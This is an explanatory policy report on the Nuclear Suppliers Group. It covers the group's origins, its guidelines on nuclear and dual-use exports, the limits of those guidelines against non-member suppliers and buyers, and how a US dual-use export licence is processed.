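# Nuclear supplier export restraint and its limits against non-members, with lessons for AI hardware and models

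## What suppliers control and how the supplier groups began

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) consists of 48 governments that coordinate their rules for exporting nuclear material, equipment and know-how. They decide by consensus and have agreed on two sets of guidelines, one for items made specially for nuclear use and one for "dual-use" items, meaning industrial goods that could also serve a weapons programme. The guidelines are not binding under international law. Each member applies them through its own licensing system, and the group never rules on a particular sale. According to the NSG's history, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the aim is to keep civil nuclear trade from helping anyone build a bomb without unjustly hindering that trade.

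Non-members are the obvious weak point of a supplier group, and they are of two kinds. An outside supplier is a state or smuggling network that can sell nuclear goods but does not belong to the group. An outside recipient is a buyer that does not meet the group's conditions, usually because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most of the treaty's roughly 190 parties can import under the NSG's guidelines without joining the group. Members can refuse to sell to an outside recipient, but they have no similar power over an outside supplier, which may accept the order they refused. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips, or consider restricting AI models, face both problems.

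### Why civil technology is hard to separate from weapons

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these materials also have civil uses. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Typical power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90%.

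Uranium fuel enriched to 5% is already most of the way to 90%, measured by the number of atoms that must be removed. *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (Katz, 2023), a graphic for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, of which seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others raises the share of uranium-235 to 5%, and removing 105 more raises it to 20%. Removing another 27 leaves seven atoms of uranium-235 and one of uranium-238, which is roughly weapons grade.

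Specialists measure enrichment effort in "separative work", which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes as the work thermodynamics requires to sort heavy and light nuclei to a given degree. On the standard formula, with natural uranium as the feed and 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste (the "tails"), about 71% of the work needed to reach 90% uranium-235 is done by the time the material reaches 5%, and about 90% by the time it reaches 20%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also gives 90% for the 20% level. With 0.2% tails, both figures change by only a percentage point or two. So a state that enriches uranium only for power stations has already learned to do most of what a weapons programme would require.

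Plutonium raises a similar difficulty. It forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel to make either new fuel or a weapon. Because suppliers cannot tell from the equipment alone which use its owner intends, they treat enrichment and reprocessing as more sensitive than reactors, and much of the argument between them has been about inspection.

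### The treaty bargain and the kinds of safeguards

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection. In return, Article IV recognises all parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages trade in it, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate on disarmament.

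Under Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. There has long been tension between this article and Article IV, which recognizes the right to peaceful nuclear energy, since a buyer that has kept its promises can reasonably ask why a group of sellers should add conditions of their own. At their 2000 review conference, the treaty's parties asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper the development of peaceful nuclear energy.

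Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In their narrowest form, they cover only the item sold and the material used or made in it, such as an imported reactor, its fuel, and the plutonium it produces. A buyer can accept these safeguards and still keep inspectors out of a reactor it built itself. Full-scope safeguards prevent this by covering all nuclear material in the state. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty already have to accept full-scope safeguards, so in practice a supplier's insistence on them affects the states that stayed out.

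Even full-scope safeguards traditionally relied on what a government declared, so a state that hid a whole facility could pass inspection at all the others. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997, gives inspectors wider access so they can look for undeclared activity, but a state has to agree to it separately.

### The Zangger Committee and India's test

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so an exporter who read the phrase strictly would lose orders to one who read it loosely. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or might soon, met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. They wanted to agree on a common reading and on terms for fair commercial competition. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. They also set three conditions for sales to a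 non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to another such state unless it also accepts safeguards.

The members decided that their committee would be informal and its decisions would not be legally binding. Most of them sent identical letters telling the head of the IAEA that they would follow the rules, and the agency published the letters on 3 September 1974. (According to the committee's 1990 history, members reached consensus by 1974, but its 2026 working paper gives the year as 1972.) The committee still exists and has 39 members.

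These conditions dealt with outside recipients and covered only the item sold. They also left out know-how, because Article III.2 mentions only material and equipment. The larger problem was that France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and took no part in the committee. In March 1974, before India's nuclear test, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee found the Zangger Committee too narrow and proposed talks with other suppliers in its *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974). Its members worried that Zangger Committee states might drop the rules if they expected France to undercut them by selling listed items without safeguards.

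On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from spent fuel of CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The National Security Archive, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as lax. But Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based largely on British government archives, says the reactor had no safeguards at all, partly because Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

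The suppliers had India's promise of peaceful use. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable the State Department sent on the day of the test, notes that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. But the two governments disagreed about what "peaceful" allowed. Firstpost reports from declassified American papers that Indian officials had insisted they were free to use reactor plutonium for a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States had told them in 1970 that it disagreed. The NPT did not settle the matter because India was not a party to it. With little or no inspection to back up the promise, the suppliers learned how India interpreted it when the device exploded.

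If the Zangger conditions had existed in 1956, they would have put the reactor and its plutonium under inspection and explicitly ruled out explosive use, so the test did not show that the conditions were useless. It did make governments take seriously the possibility that a reactor sold for research could be used to make a bomb, and it gave the United States a reason to bring France into talks among suppliers.

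### The London meetings, 1975–77

In the summer of 1974, Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, took up the idea of a suppliers' conference. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a National Security Archive collection, shows that he chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public one. He also wanted other governments to share the work. The Soviet Union, Britain and Canada agreed to come. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and American officials thought Japan was also unlikely to join without France.

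French officials feared that they would look like members of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or be isolated in the talks. To address both fears, Kissinger assured them that decisions would require consensus, contracts already signed would not be affected, and meetings would be confidential. France attended, and the seven governments met in London in April 1975. Everybody involved knew that, under consensus, the supplier least willing to accept restrictions would set the standard. When French officials remarked that the result would be the least common denominator, the State Department's George Vest replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

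France, the reluctant seller, set the group's standard on full-scope safeguards. Canada pressed hard for them as a condition of supply. Stewart reports that before the September 1975 meeting, the British believed four of the seven governments supported the condition and two more would accept it if France did. France, which had rejected the NPT, refused because its officials saw the condition as a way of imposing the treaty on buyers. The British suggested a compromise, the "contamination" principle, under which safeguards would extend to any plant that safeguarded material passed through. Canada eventually gave way, partly because Kissinger had worked hard to bring France into the group and would not push it out over this issue.

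By November 1975 the group had agreed on its guidelines. Buyers had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, safeguards had to cover the transferred items, and suppliers were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group's trigger list extended the Zangger list to cover technology as well as equipment. The group also grew to fifteen members, adding states from both sides of the Cold War.

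In January 1978 the fifteen governments sent letters to the IAEA, which published them with the guidelines the next month as a *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). American diplomats had been unhappy about publishing guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, but they wanted to quiet talk of a secret cartel. Some of the letters went beyond the guidelines. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would supply only states whose whole nuclear activity was under safeguards, and the Soviet Union wanted all suppliers to adopt that rule. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland, however, admitted that they did not yet have the laws to control technology transfers as the guidelines required.

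After a full meeting in September 1977, the group did not convene again until 1991, though its guidelines remained in place. Stewart attributes this gap mainly to France's refusal to agree to full-scope safeguards and to a change of priorities in Washington. President Carter's administration cared most about stopping reprocessing and moved that argument to a separate international study. France also warned that developing countries would see further meetings as suppliers ganging up on them.

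The gap mattered because buyers were changing their methods. As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was seeking inverters, electrical devices common in industry, some of which can also run enrichment centrifuges. Inverters were not on the trigger list. Britain had no meeting at which to raise the matter, so it controlled its own exports and then approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that might. It did not approach a further group that could probably make them if they wished, including India, China, South Korea, Israel, South Africa and Brazil. That last group fairly represents the outside-supplier problem as officials saw it in 1978.

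Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would likely have become a key forum for controlling such goods. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about what fifteen governments would have agreed to. The British also had reasons to avoid the group in this case, because they were wary of involving Moscow in anything to do with Pakistan and because France preferred informal approaches.

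### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

The extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was a party to the NPT. According to the NSG's own history, which does not name Iraq, the country had acquired dual-use items not covered by the guidelines and used them to build trigger-list items. Restricting sales of finished equipment does little if the buyer can order the parts and machine tools to make it.

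The suppliers met in The Hague in March 1991, for the first time in fourteen years, and set up a working group on dual-use goods. A year later, in Warsaw, they adopted the dual-use list. They also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use export, and not to approve a sale that another member had refused without first consulting that member. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, later insisted that suppliers had known about the dual-use problem before Iraq, and that the war created the political support for a quick agreement. The British files on inverters support his account.

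At the same Warsaw meeting, members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. Canada had argued for this condition in 1975 and lost. By now several members, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards on their own, and the NPT's 1990 review conference had produced a recommendation that all suppliers do so. Most importantly, France had changed its mind. It announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT and did so in August 1992. According to Stewart, the shock of Iraq and the end of the Cold War both helped bring this about. The new condition would not have stopped Iraq, which as a party to the treaty was already bound to accept such safeguards. Iraq had exposed a different problem, that an inspected state could have hidden facilities, and the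 remedies for that were the dual-use list and, from 1997, the Additional Protocol.

In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition for new supply, which gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule the backing of many states that had not helped write it. India, Israel and Pakistan, the buyers most affected by the condition, had never joined the treaty and so were not part of this endorsement.

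## What the written guidelines require

The NSG's guidelines are two short documents with long lists of goods attached. Part 1, on nuclear items, has eighteen numbered paragraphs, and Part 2, on dual-use items, has ten. Most of the paragraphs cover what a supplier should obtain from a buyer, or find out about the buyer, before authorising a sale.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) covers nuclear items, and its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers dual-use items. The IAEA published newer editions of both on 21 April 2026, but the rules appear unchanged. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) gave an identical outline of the paragraphs when it explained its guidelines to diplomats in New York that May, and the changes it has announced since 2023 concern the lists of controlled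 items.

### Conditions for nuclear items

A supplier should sell a trigger-list item, such as a reactor or its fuel, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only after the buyer's government has given a formal assurance "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device". A government that has given this assurance cannot justify a nuclear device by calling it peaceful, as India did in 1974.

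The supplier and the buyer should also agree on physical protection, which means guarding plants and material against theft and unauthorised use. The buyer's government is responsible for carrying it out. The 2011 edition, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), required levels of protection that the suppliers had agreed among themselves. In 2013 members changed the guidelines to refer to the IAEA's published recommendations instead, so the standard now comes from an agency to which most buyers belong.

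Full-scope safeguards are the most demanding of the general conditions. Under paragraph 4(a), suppliers should transfer listed items only when the buyer's agreement with the IAEA is in force and extends to its "current and future peaceful activities". The 2003 edition, the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2003), did not cover what happens if inspections later stop. Members agreed on fallback arrangements in 2005. The buyer's government now promises that if its agreement with the IAEA ends, it will accept safeguards on everything the supplier transferred and anything derived from it. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out another form of verification, and a buyer that rejects it should return the items if the supplier asks. Taking back a reactor after years of operation would be very difficult, so the promise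 to return items probably matters more for fuel and spare equipment.

Paragraph 4 has two exceptions, one of which is for safety. A supplier may sell to a state without full-scope safeguards "only in exceptional cases", when the sale is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are themselves under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and consult them "if appropriate". The paragraph does not specify who decides what is essential, so in practice the supplier does.

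The other exception is a grandfather clause for agreements and contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992, around the time members adopted the full-scope condition. For a government that accepts the guidelines later, the cut-off is the date it accepts them. Such a clause was hard to avoid, since few governments would join a group that made them break signed contracts. But "agreements" is a broad word, and the clause doesn't require the old agreement to name a particular reactor or to be public. China, which joined in 2004, has relied on the clause for reactors in Pakistan. Sales under it still need IAEA safeguards on the items sold, and suppliers "undertake to strive" to apply the full condition as early as possible.

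Members adopted the best-known exception, for India, in 2008 as a separate policy statement that is not in Part 1. The group summarises the statement in its account of its history and rules, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Someone who read only the guidelines would conclude that India could not buy a new reactor from any member.

Paragraph 9 deals with resale. The buyer promises that if it passes an item on, the next recipient will give the same assurances that it gave itself. The promise also covers trigger-list items that come out of a plant the supplier sold, or that the buyer made with the supplier's equipment or technology. In three cases a promise is not enough and the original supplier has to consent:

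- resale by a state that does not itself require full-scope safeguards of its customers
- resale of plants, equipment or technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production, including plants and equipment of the same type that derive from the original sale
- resale of heavy water or of material usable in weapons

These controls apply to resale to any state, including the five nuclear-weapon states. They are also the only controls in Part 1 that affect potential suppliers outside the group. A non-member that learned to build reactors from a member's technology has promised by contract to pass on the member's conditions, but one that developed its own technology, or bought it from a supplier that required no such promise, has no such obligation.

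A buyer can meet every one of these conditions and still be a proliferation risk, as Iraq was. In 1994 members therefore added the non-proliferation principle. "Notwithstanding other provisions", suppliers should authorise a sale only when they are satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or, under a later addition, to nuclear terrorism. The group says this covers the "rare but important cases" in which a state's treaty membership does not guarantee that it shares the treaty's aims. A supplier can use the principle to refuse a buyer that has met the formal conditions, but not to waive those conditions for a buyer it trusts.

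Under paragraph 17, suppliers that believe a buyer has broken its undertakings should consult promptly and, while they do so, avoid prejudicing measures the others may take. Since 2005 there has also been a procedure for suspending supply. If the IAEA's governing board finds a buyer in non-compliance, or decides that it cannot verify that the buyer has diverted nothing, the group will hold an extraordinary plenary within a month. At that meeting the members only "review the situation, compare national policies and decide on an appropriate response". The authority to suspend sales stays with each government or with the UN Security Council.

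### Enrichment and reprocessing

Before 2011, the guidelines dealt with the most sensitive sales in two short paragraphs. Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material. If they did sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant, they should encourage the buyer to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant. The buyer of an enrichment plant should agree not to design or operate it to produce uranium above 20% enrichment without the supplier's consent. The guidelines included no test of restraint, so a government could sell an enrichment plant to a doubtful buyer and claim it had exercised restraint, and nobody could have used the text to prove it wrong.

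In July 2011 the members replaced both paragraphs. The new version still opens with a "policy of restraint", and it adds a particular warning about states whose companies or institutes have had dual-use purchases refused by more than one member. But it goes on to say when a supplier should not sell. Suppliers should refuse enrichment and reprocessing plants, equipment and technology to any recipient that fails to meet "at least, all" of six criteria:

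1. The recipient is a party to the NPT and fully complies with it.
2. It has a clean record with the IAEA. The agency's staff have not reported it for a breach of its safeguards agreement in a report that the board is still considering. The board is not calling on it to take further steps to comply or to build confidence that its programme is peaceful. And the staff have not reported that they are currently unable to apply its safeguards agreement.
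3. It adheres to the NSG guidelines, and it has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls of the kind described in Resolution 1540, a 2004 decision that obliges all states to have them.
4. It has concluded an agreement with the supplier's government that includes assurances on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
5. It has committed itself to the supplier to apply agreed standards of physical protection, based on current international guidelines.
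6. It has committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards and adheres to accepted international safety conventions.

The first criterion excludes India, Israel and Pakistan whatever else they do. The second stops applying to a state with a bad record once the IAEA's board or the Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances of peaceful purpose. It also counts only "serious breaches of proliferation concern", so a late report or a bookkeeping error does not disqualify a state. The third is weaker than it looks, because a state meets half of it by telling the Security Council that its controls are effective, whether or not they are.

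Outsiders can check much of this list against public records, which was the main gain over the old wording. The list still leaves both supplier and buyer room for judgement. Suppliers should consult the buyer to make sure that the plant is for peaceful purposes only, and may take into account "any relevant factors" at their national discretion, so a government can refuse a buyer that meets all six criteria. Under the next paragraph, however, every state that meets them is "eligible", and the special arrangements for enrichment may not take away such states' rights. This wording addresses the old complaint about Article IV of the NPT. The members left open how a supplier should weigh a buyer's eligibility against its own discretion.

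Paragraph 6(c) adds a condition on inspection. Suppliers should authorise these transfers only when the recipient has brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement (the IAEA's term for full-scope safeguards) and "an Additional Protocol based on the Model Additional Protocol", "or, pending this, is implementing ...". This alternative includes "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials", with the approval of the IAEA's Board of Governors.

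The regional arrangement fits Argentina and Brazil, two members that have inspected each other's nuclear material through a joint agency since 1991. Whether other states can use the alternative depends on how one reads "including". If a regional arrangement is required, very few states could use it. If it is only an example, any state with suitable agreements that the board has approved might qualify, and a buyer could put off the Additional Protocol. "Pending this" suggests that the buyer is working toward a protocol, but the guidelines set no deadline and don't require the buyer to have signed a protocol. The looser reading would help a state such as Saudi Arabia if it sought enrichment technology before accepting a protocol.

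Paragraph 7 adds rules that apply only to enrichment. It keeps the 20% limit but changes the terms. The buyer's undertaking should now be legally binding, and the supplier can no longer lift the limit simply by consenting. But the wording is also softer, since the buyer formerly "should agree" to the limit and suppliers now "should seek" its undertaking. They should also seek to design and build the plant so that it cannot enrich above 20%, "to the greatest extent practicable". The limit keeps the buyer's uranium below weapons grade, but most of the work of enriching to weapons grade is done by 20%, so the limit's value depends largely on whether the buyer could build a second plant without one.

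The guidelines also aim to keep buyers from copying enrichment plants. For any enrichment technology that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, which includes the gas centrifuge, suppliers should as far as practicable avoid transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology". They should seek an agreement to supply equipment or a working plant "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". The buyer gets the information it needs to license the plant, install it and run it safely, but not the information needed to make the machines. A government that later expelled the inspectors would still have the plant, but it would have trouble replacing broken machines or building a hidden copy.

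The rule does not cover reprocessing, for which Part 1 has the six criteria and the condition on inspection but no ban on replication. It covers newer enrichment methods only when their developers are about to deploy a prototype. It also applies to customers, not to partners in a "cooperative enrichment enterprise", who may share enabling technology among themselves if they agree to. Such an enterprise can be as small as two companies from different countries working together. This exception let existing multinational enrichment companies carry on as before, but it also puts a state that enters as a partner in a much better position to learn the technology than one that buys a finished plant.

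### Conditions for dual-use items

The dual-use list includes machine tools, furnaces, robots and vibration test equipment, most of which go to non-nuclear factories. Requiring full-scope safeguards in the buyer's country for every such sale would be impractical, so Part 2 asks suppliers to judge each sale individually. Suppliers should not authorise a transfer for use in a "nuclear explosive activity" in a non-nuclear-weapon state, or in a fuel-cycle activity there that is not under IAEA safeguards. They should also refuse when there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to such uses or to nuclear terrorism, or when the transfer would be contrary to the aim of averting proliferation.

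Nine factors guide the judgement. Several concern the country:

- whether it has joined the NPT or a similar treaty and has safeguards on all its peaceful activities
- whether, if it has not joined, it is running or building facilities outside safeguards
- whether its government supports non-proliferation and keeps its obligations
- whether weak export controls there create a risk that the goods, or copies of them, will travel on

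The others concern the buyer and the purchase. Suppliers should ask whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. They should also ask whether the item is for an enrichment or reprocessing plant and whether there is a risk of terrorism. The remaining questions are whether the buyer has engaged in secret or illegal procurement, whether another application for the same buyer has failed, and whether an earlier purchase was diverted. Part 2 sets no weights or thresholds, so two honest licensing officers could reach different decisions from the same nine answers.

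Treaty membership and full-scope safeguards are thus a condition in Part 1 and one consideration in Part 2. An outside recipient that cannot buy a reactor may still buy a machine tool if the supplier believes the stated use. Before authorising the sale, the supplier should obtain the end-user's statement of how and where it will use the goods, and an assurance that neither the goods nor any copy of them will be used in a nuclear explosive programme or an unsafeguarded nuclear programme. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain an assurance that nobody there will resell the goods to a third country without the supplier's consent.

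A list of dual-use goods always has gaps, because a buyer can look for an item just below the listed performance or one that nobody thought to list. In 2004 members added a catch-all control, under which national law should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. The wording is narrower than the rest of Part 2 because it leaves out unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activities. Read literally, it would not cover unlisted pumps for a secret enrichment plant unless someone connected the plant to a weapon. Members may go further, since paragraph 8 leaves each of them free to apply the guidelines to other items.

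Controls on technology and software do not apply to basic scientific research or to anything "in the public domain", which Part 2 defines as technology or software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. They also exempt software on general retail sale that the user can install without much help.

Under paragraph 9, suppliers should exchange information and consult with other adhering states "as necessary and appropriate". The paragraph does not include the commitment not to undercut another member's refusal, which the group's history places among separate procedures from 1992. Paragraph 10, the last, says only that the adherence of all states "would be welcome".

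A government that wants to take up this invitation writes to the head of the IAEA that it will act in accordance with the guidelines. The group says its members do not verify such declarations. It also says adherence brings a non-member "no rights or privileges", which slightly understates the benefits. Adherence is one of the six criteria for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology, and it relieves a country of the extra assurance on reselling dual-use goods. These advantages are small for a state that wants neither to buy that technology nor to resell dual-use goods more easily. Membership requires a separate application. Members then consider whether the government can supply listed items, acts in accordance with the guidelines, has export-control law to back them, complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and supports non-proliferation efforts generally.

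### Which words bind

The twenty-eight numbered paragraphs usually use "should" and never "shall", the word treaty drafters normally use for an obligation, so every rule in the guidelines is legally only advice. The legal obligation comes from Article III.2 of the NPT, which requires safeguards only on the nuclear material that a sale involves. A member that dropped the guidelines would still have that duty, but it would be free to sell to a state whose other plants were closed to inspectors.

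The guidelines carry more weight politically because of the accompanying letters. In the 2011 letter, the chair, writing for 46 named governments, stated that they "have decided to act in accordance with the Guidelines so revised" and to implement them under their national legislation. Each government has thus promised to follow the text's recommendations, and the content of that promise depends on the wording of each rule.

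| Wording | Where it occurs | What a member has promised |
|---|---|---|
| "should authorise … only when" or "should not authorise" | assurance against explosives, full-scope safeguards, six criteria, Additional Protocol or its alternative, non-proliferation principle | To refuse the sale if the condition fails |
| "will" | no prejudicial action during consultations, extraordinary plenary, licensing of unlisted items | To follow a procedure |
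| "should seek", "avoid, as far as practicable", "should consider" | 20% limit, rule against copying, suspension of supply during an investigation | To make an effort, or at least to think about it |
| "should encourage", "are encouraged", "would be welcome" | multinational plants, sharing of catch-all refusals, adherence by all states | Very little |
| "reserve the right" | stricter national conditions | Nothing, as this is a permission |

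The table also shows that the 2011 reform was strong on who may buy enrichment technology but weak on how it must be supplied. The criteria for buyers use the firmest language in the guidelines. The supply rules, including the one against copying, require suppliers only to try, so a supplier that failed to get the buyer's agreement could argue that it had kept its promise.

The written guidelines are good evidence of what governments have promised, and others can use them to recognise a breach once they learn the facts of a sale, but they are not evidence of how governments behave. The group's documents contain few facts about sales because it does not rule on them and keeps its meetings confidential. It does claim in the 2026 IAEA circular that members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. It gives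 no figures, and the claim would be just as true if members hardly ever refused anyone.

### How members change the rules

Any change to Part 1 requires unanimous consent, so each of the 48 governments has a veto, which makes the rules hard to tighten or loosen. The paragraphs on safeguards, enrichment and retransfer in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) have the same wording as those of 2023. Members are supposed to review the arrangements for enrichment every five years in the light of new technology and commercial practice. They completed a review in 2024 and decided that no change was necessary.

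The group has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the official record, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. An annual plenary has overall responsibility, and its chair usually changes each year. Between plenaries, a Consultative Group discusses the guidelines and the lists. It can refer technical questions to a group of experts, who consider whether a list entry is obsolete or a new technology needs one.

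Most of the change is in the lists. The first dual-use list, in 1992, had about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. A full review of both lists between 2010 and 2013 produced 54 amendments. In 2025 the members adjusted the temperature range for one type of industrial gas-expansion machine and added helium to the entry. The trigger list leaves more to interpretation than the dual-use list. It gives illustrative examples of goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and a supplier has to decide whether an item fits that description. The dual-use list is definitive and its entries are narrow, because a vague entry for machine tools would require licences for a large part of ordinary industry.

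The plenary's public statements contain much less than this technical work. The Department of International Relations and Cooperation's *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from the host government in Cape Town, has four paragraphs. Members reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines, welcomed growing adherence by other states, and exchanged views on the geopolitical environment. The statement does not mention any country of concern, whereas in 2019 members publicly noted that UN resolutions prohibit the supply of all listed items to North Korea. Outsiders cannot tell whether members had less to say in 2025 or could agree on less, though the second is an obvious possibility because the group decides by consensus.

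At the NPT review conference in May 2026, the group was mostly concerned with how it looks to non-members. Speaking for the group's chair, the Argentine ambassador called the guidelines "voluntary" and presented them as tools that can help every party to the treaty control its exports (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). The group's written account from the same spring describes them as a public good. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports the same theme among members, alongside criticism from developing states. The group acknowledges the complaint that it imposes requirements on countries that had no part in writing them. It answers in part that most members are themselves major importers of nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as anyone else. That is a fair reply to the charge of a double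 standard, but it does not give non-members a say in the rules.

The group publishes agreed changes to its lists on its website after the plenary. Every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA, which circulates them to its member states for information. The IAEA does not adopt or enforce the guidelines, which become legally binding only when a government writes them into its own law. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the commission regulates exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods.

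Members also choose their own timing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group encourages governments to be timely, but lets each one act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA edition. Even a government that regards the changes as commitments can take years to adopt them. The American rule in the Federal Register's *Commerce Control List* (2023) appeared on 18 August 2023, and the Commerce Department said it was making the changes to fulfil American commitments to the group. WTTL's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update* (2023) shows that the rule put into effect changes to the dual-use list from the plenaries of June 2019 and June 2022, and that the IAEA had published the 2019 changes in October 2019. For almost four years, an exporter in a faster-moving country could have been working under a different version of the list from its American competitors.

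## How an export licence is decided

Suppose a factory in a country outside the NSG asks an American company for the price of a precision machine tool. The company deals only with the US government for an export licence, and the government decides under American law. But many of the questions officials ask about the sale come from the NSG's guidelines.

### An order for a machine tool

The company first has to classify the tool by checking whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses these goods, spreads the NSG's entries over several chapters of the list. In 2014, when it adopted changes that NSG members had made between 2005 and 2013, it had to amend the chapters on special materials, materials processing, electronics, and sensors and lasers. Machine tools come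 under materials processing, and whether an entry applies depends largely on the tool's precision. A slightly less precise model may need no licence for most destinations. Companies usually classify their own goods, though they can ask the bureau for a ruling. If a company misclassifies a tool, by mistake or on purpose, officials may never see the sale.

Under the American catch-all control, an unlisted tool still needs a licence if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer wants it for nuclear weapons or for nuclear work outside safeguards. This control is wider than the group's own version. The bureau can also notify a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence.

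Next the company gets the buyer's end-user statement. Sales staff often know more about a buyer than any official, and the bureau asks exporters to watch for warning signs, such as a buyer that turns down the usual installation and training. But the company wants the order, so it has a reason not to check closely.

The company then applies for a licence. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application, and each has 30 days to make a recommendation. The Energy Department oversees the American weapons laboratories, so its staff can judge whether the tool suits the factory's stated purpose or would make more sense in a weapons programme. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides, and a department that loses can appeal, ultimately to the President. But the other departments can review an application only if Commerce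 passes it on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, once found this to be a weak point. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO, 1994) recommended changes to ensure that the most sensitive applications reached reviewers outside Commerce.

Intelligence agencies can search their records for the buyer's name, address, directors and shipping agent. If they find nothing, the buyer may be honest, or it may be a front company set up last month. Officials who still have doubts can visit the buyer before deciding, but rarely do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year counts 54 such visits. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, for every kind of dual-use good. It took an average of 62 days per application, against a statutory benchmark of 90.

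### After a refusal

If Washington refuses, it notifies the other NSG members through the information system it runs for the group. The factory still wants a machine tool, so it writes to a German manufacturer. The manufacturer applies for a licence from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which licenses nuclear and dual-use exports and consults ministries in politically sensitive cases. BAFA's officials should find the American notification and, under the no-undercut rule, consult Washington before approving the sale.

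Germany can hear the American reasons and still approve the sale, because the rule requires consultation but not consent. The rule still has some force because a government that has been warned cannot later claim ignorance, and it knows an ally will be watching. But American officials may be unwilling to explain a refusal that rests on secret intelligence, and the two sides may disagree about whether the German machine is similar enough for the rule to apply.

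The same commitment is law in the European Union. Its 2021 dual-use regulation requires a national authority to check whether another EU country has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, to consult that country before deciding. If the authority then approves the sale, it has to explain its decision to the other EU countries. BAFA has a legal duty to consult France about a French refusal, but only a political commitment to consult the United States about an American one. If a manufacturer is in a country outside the NSG, its government has no such duty or commitment.

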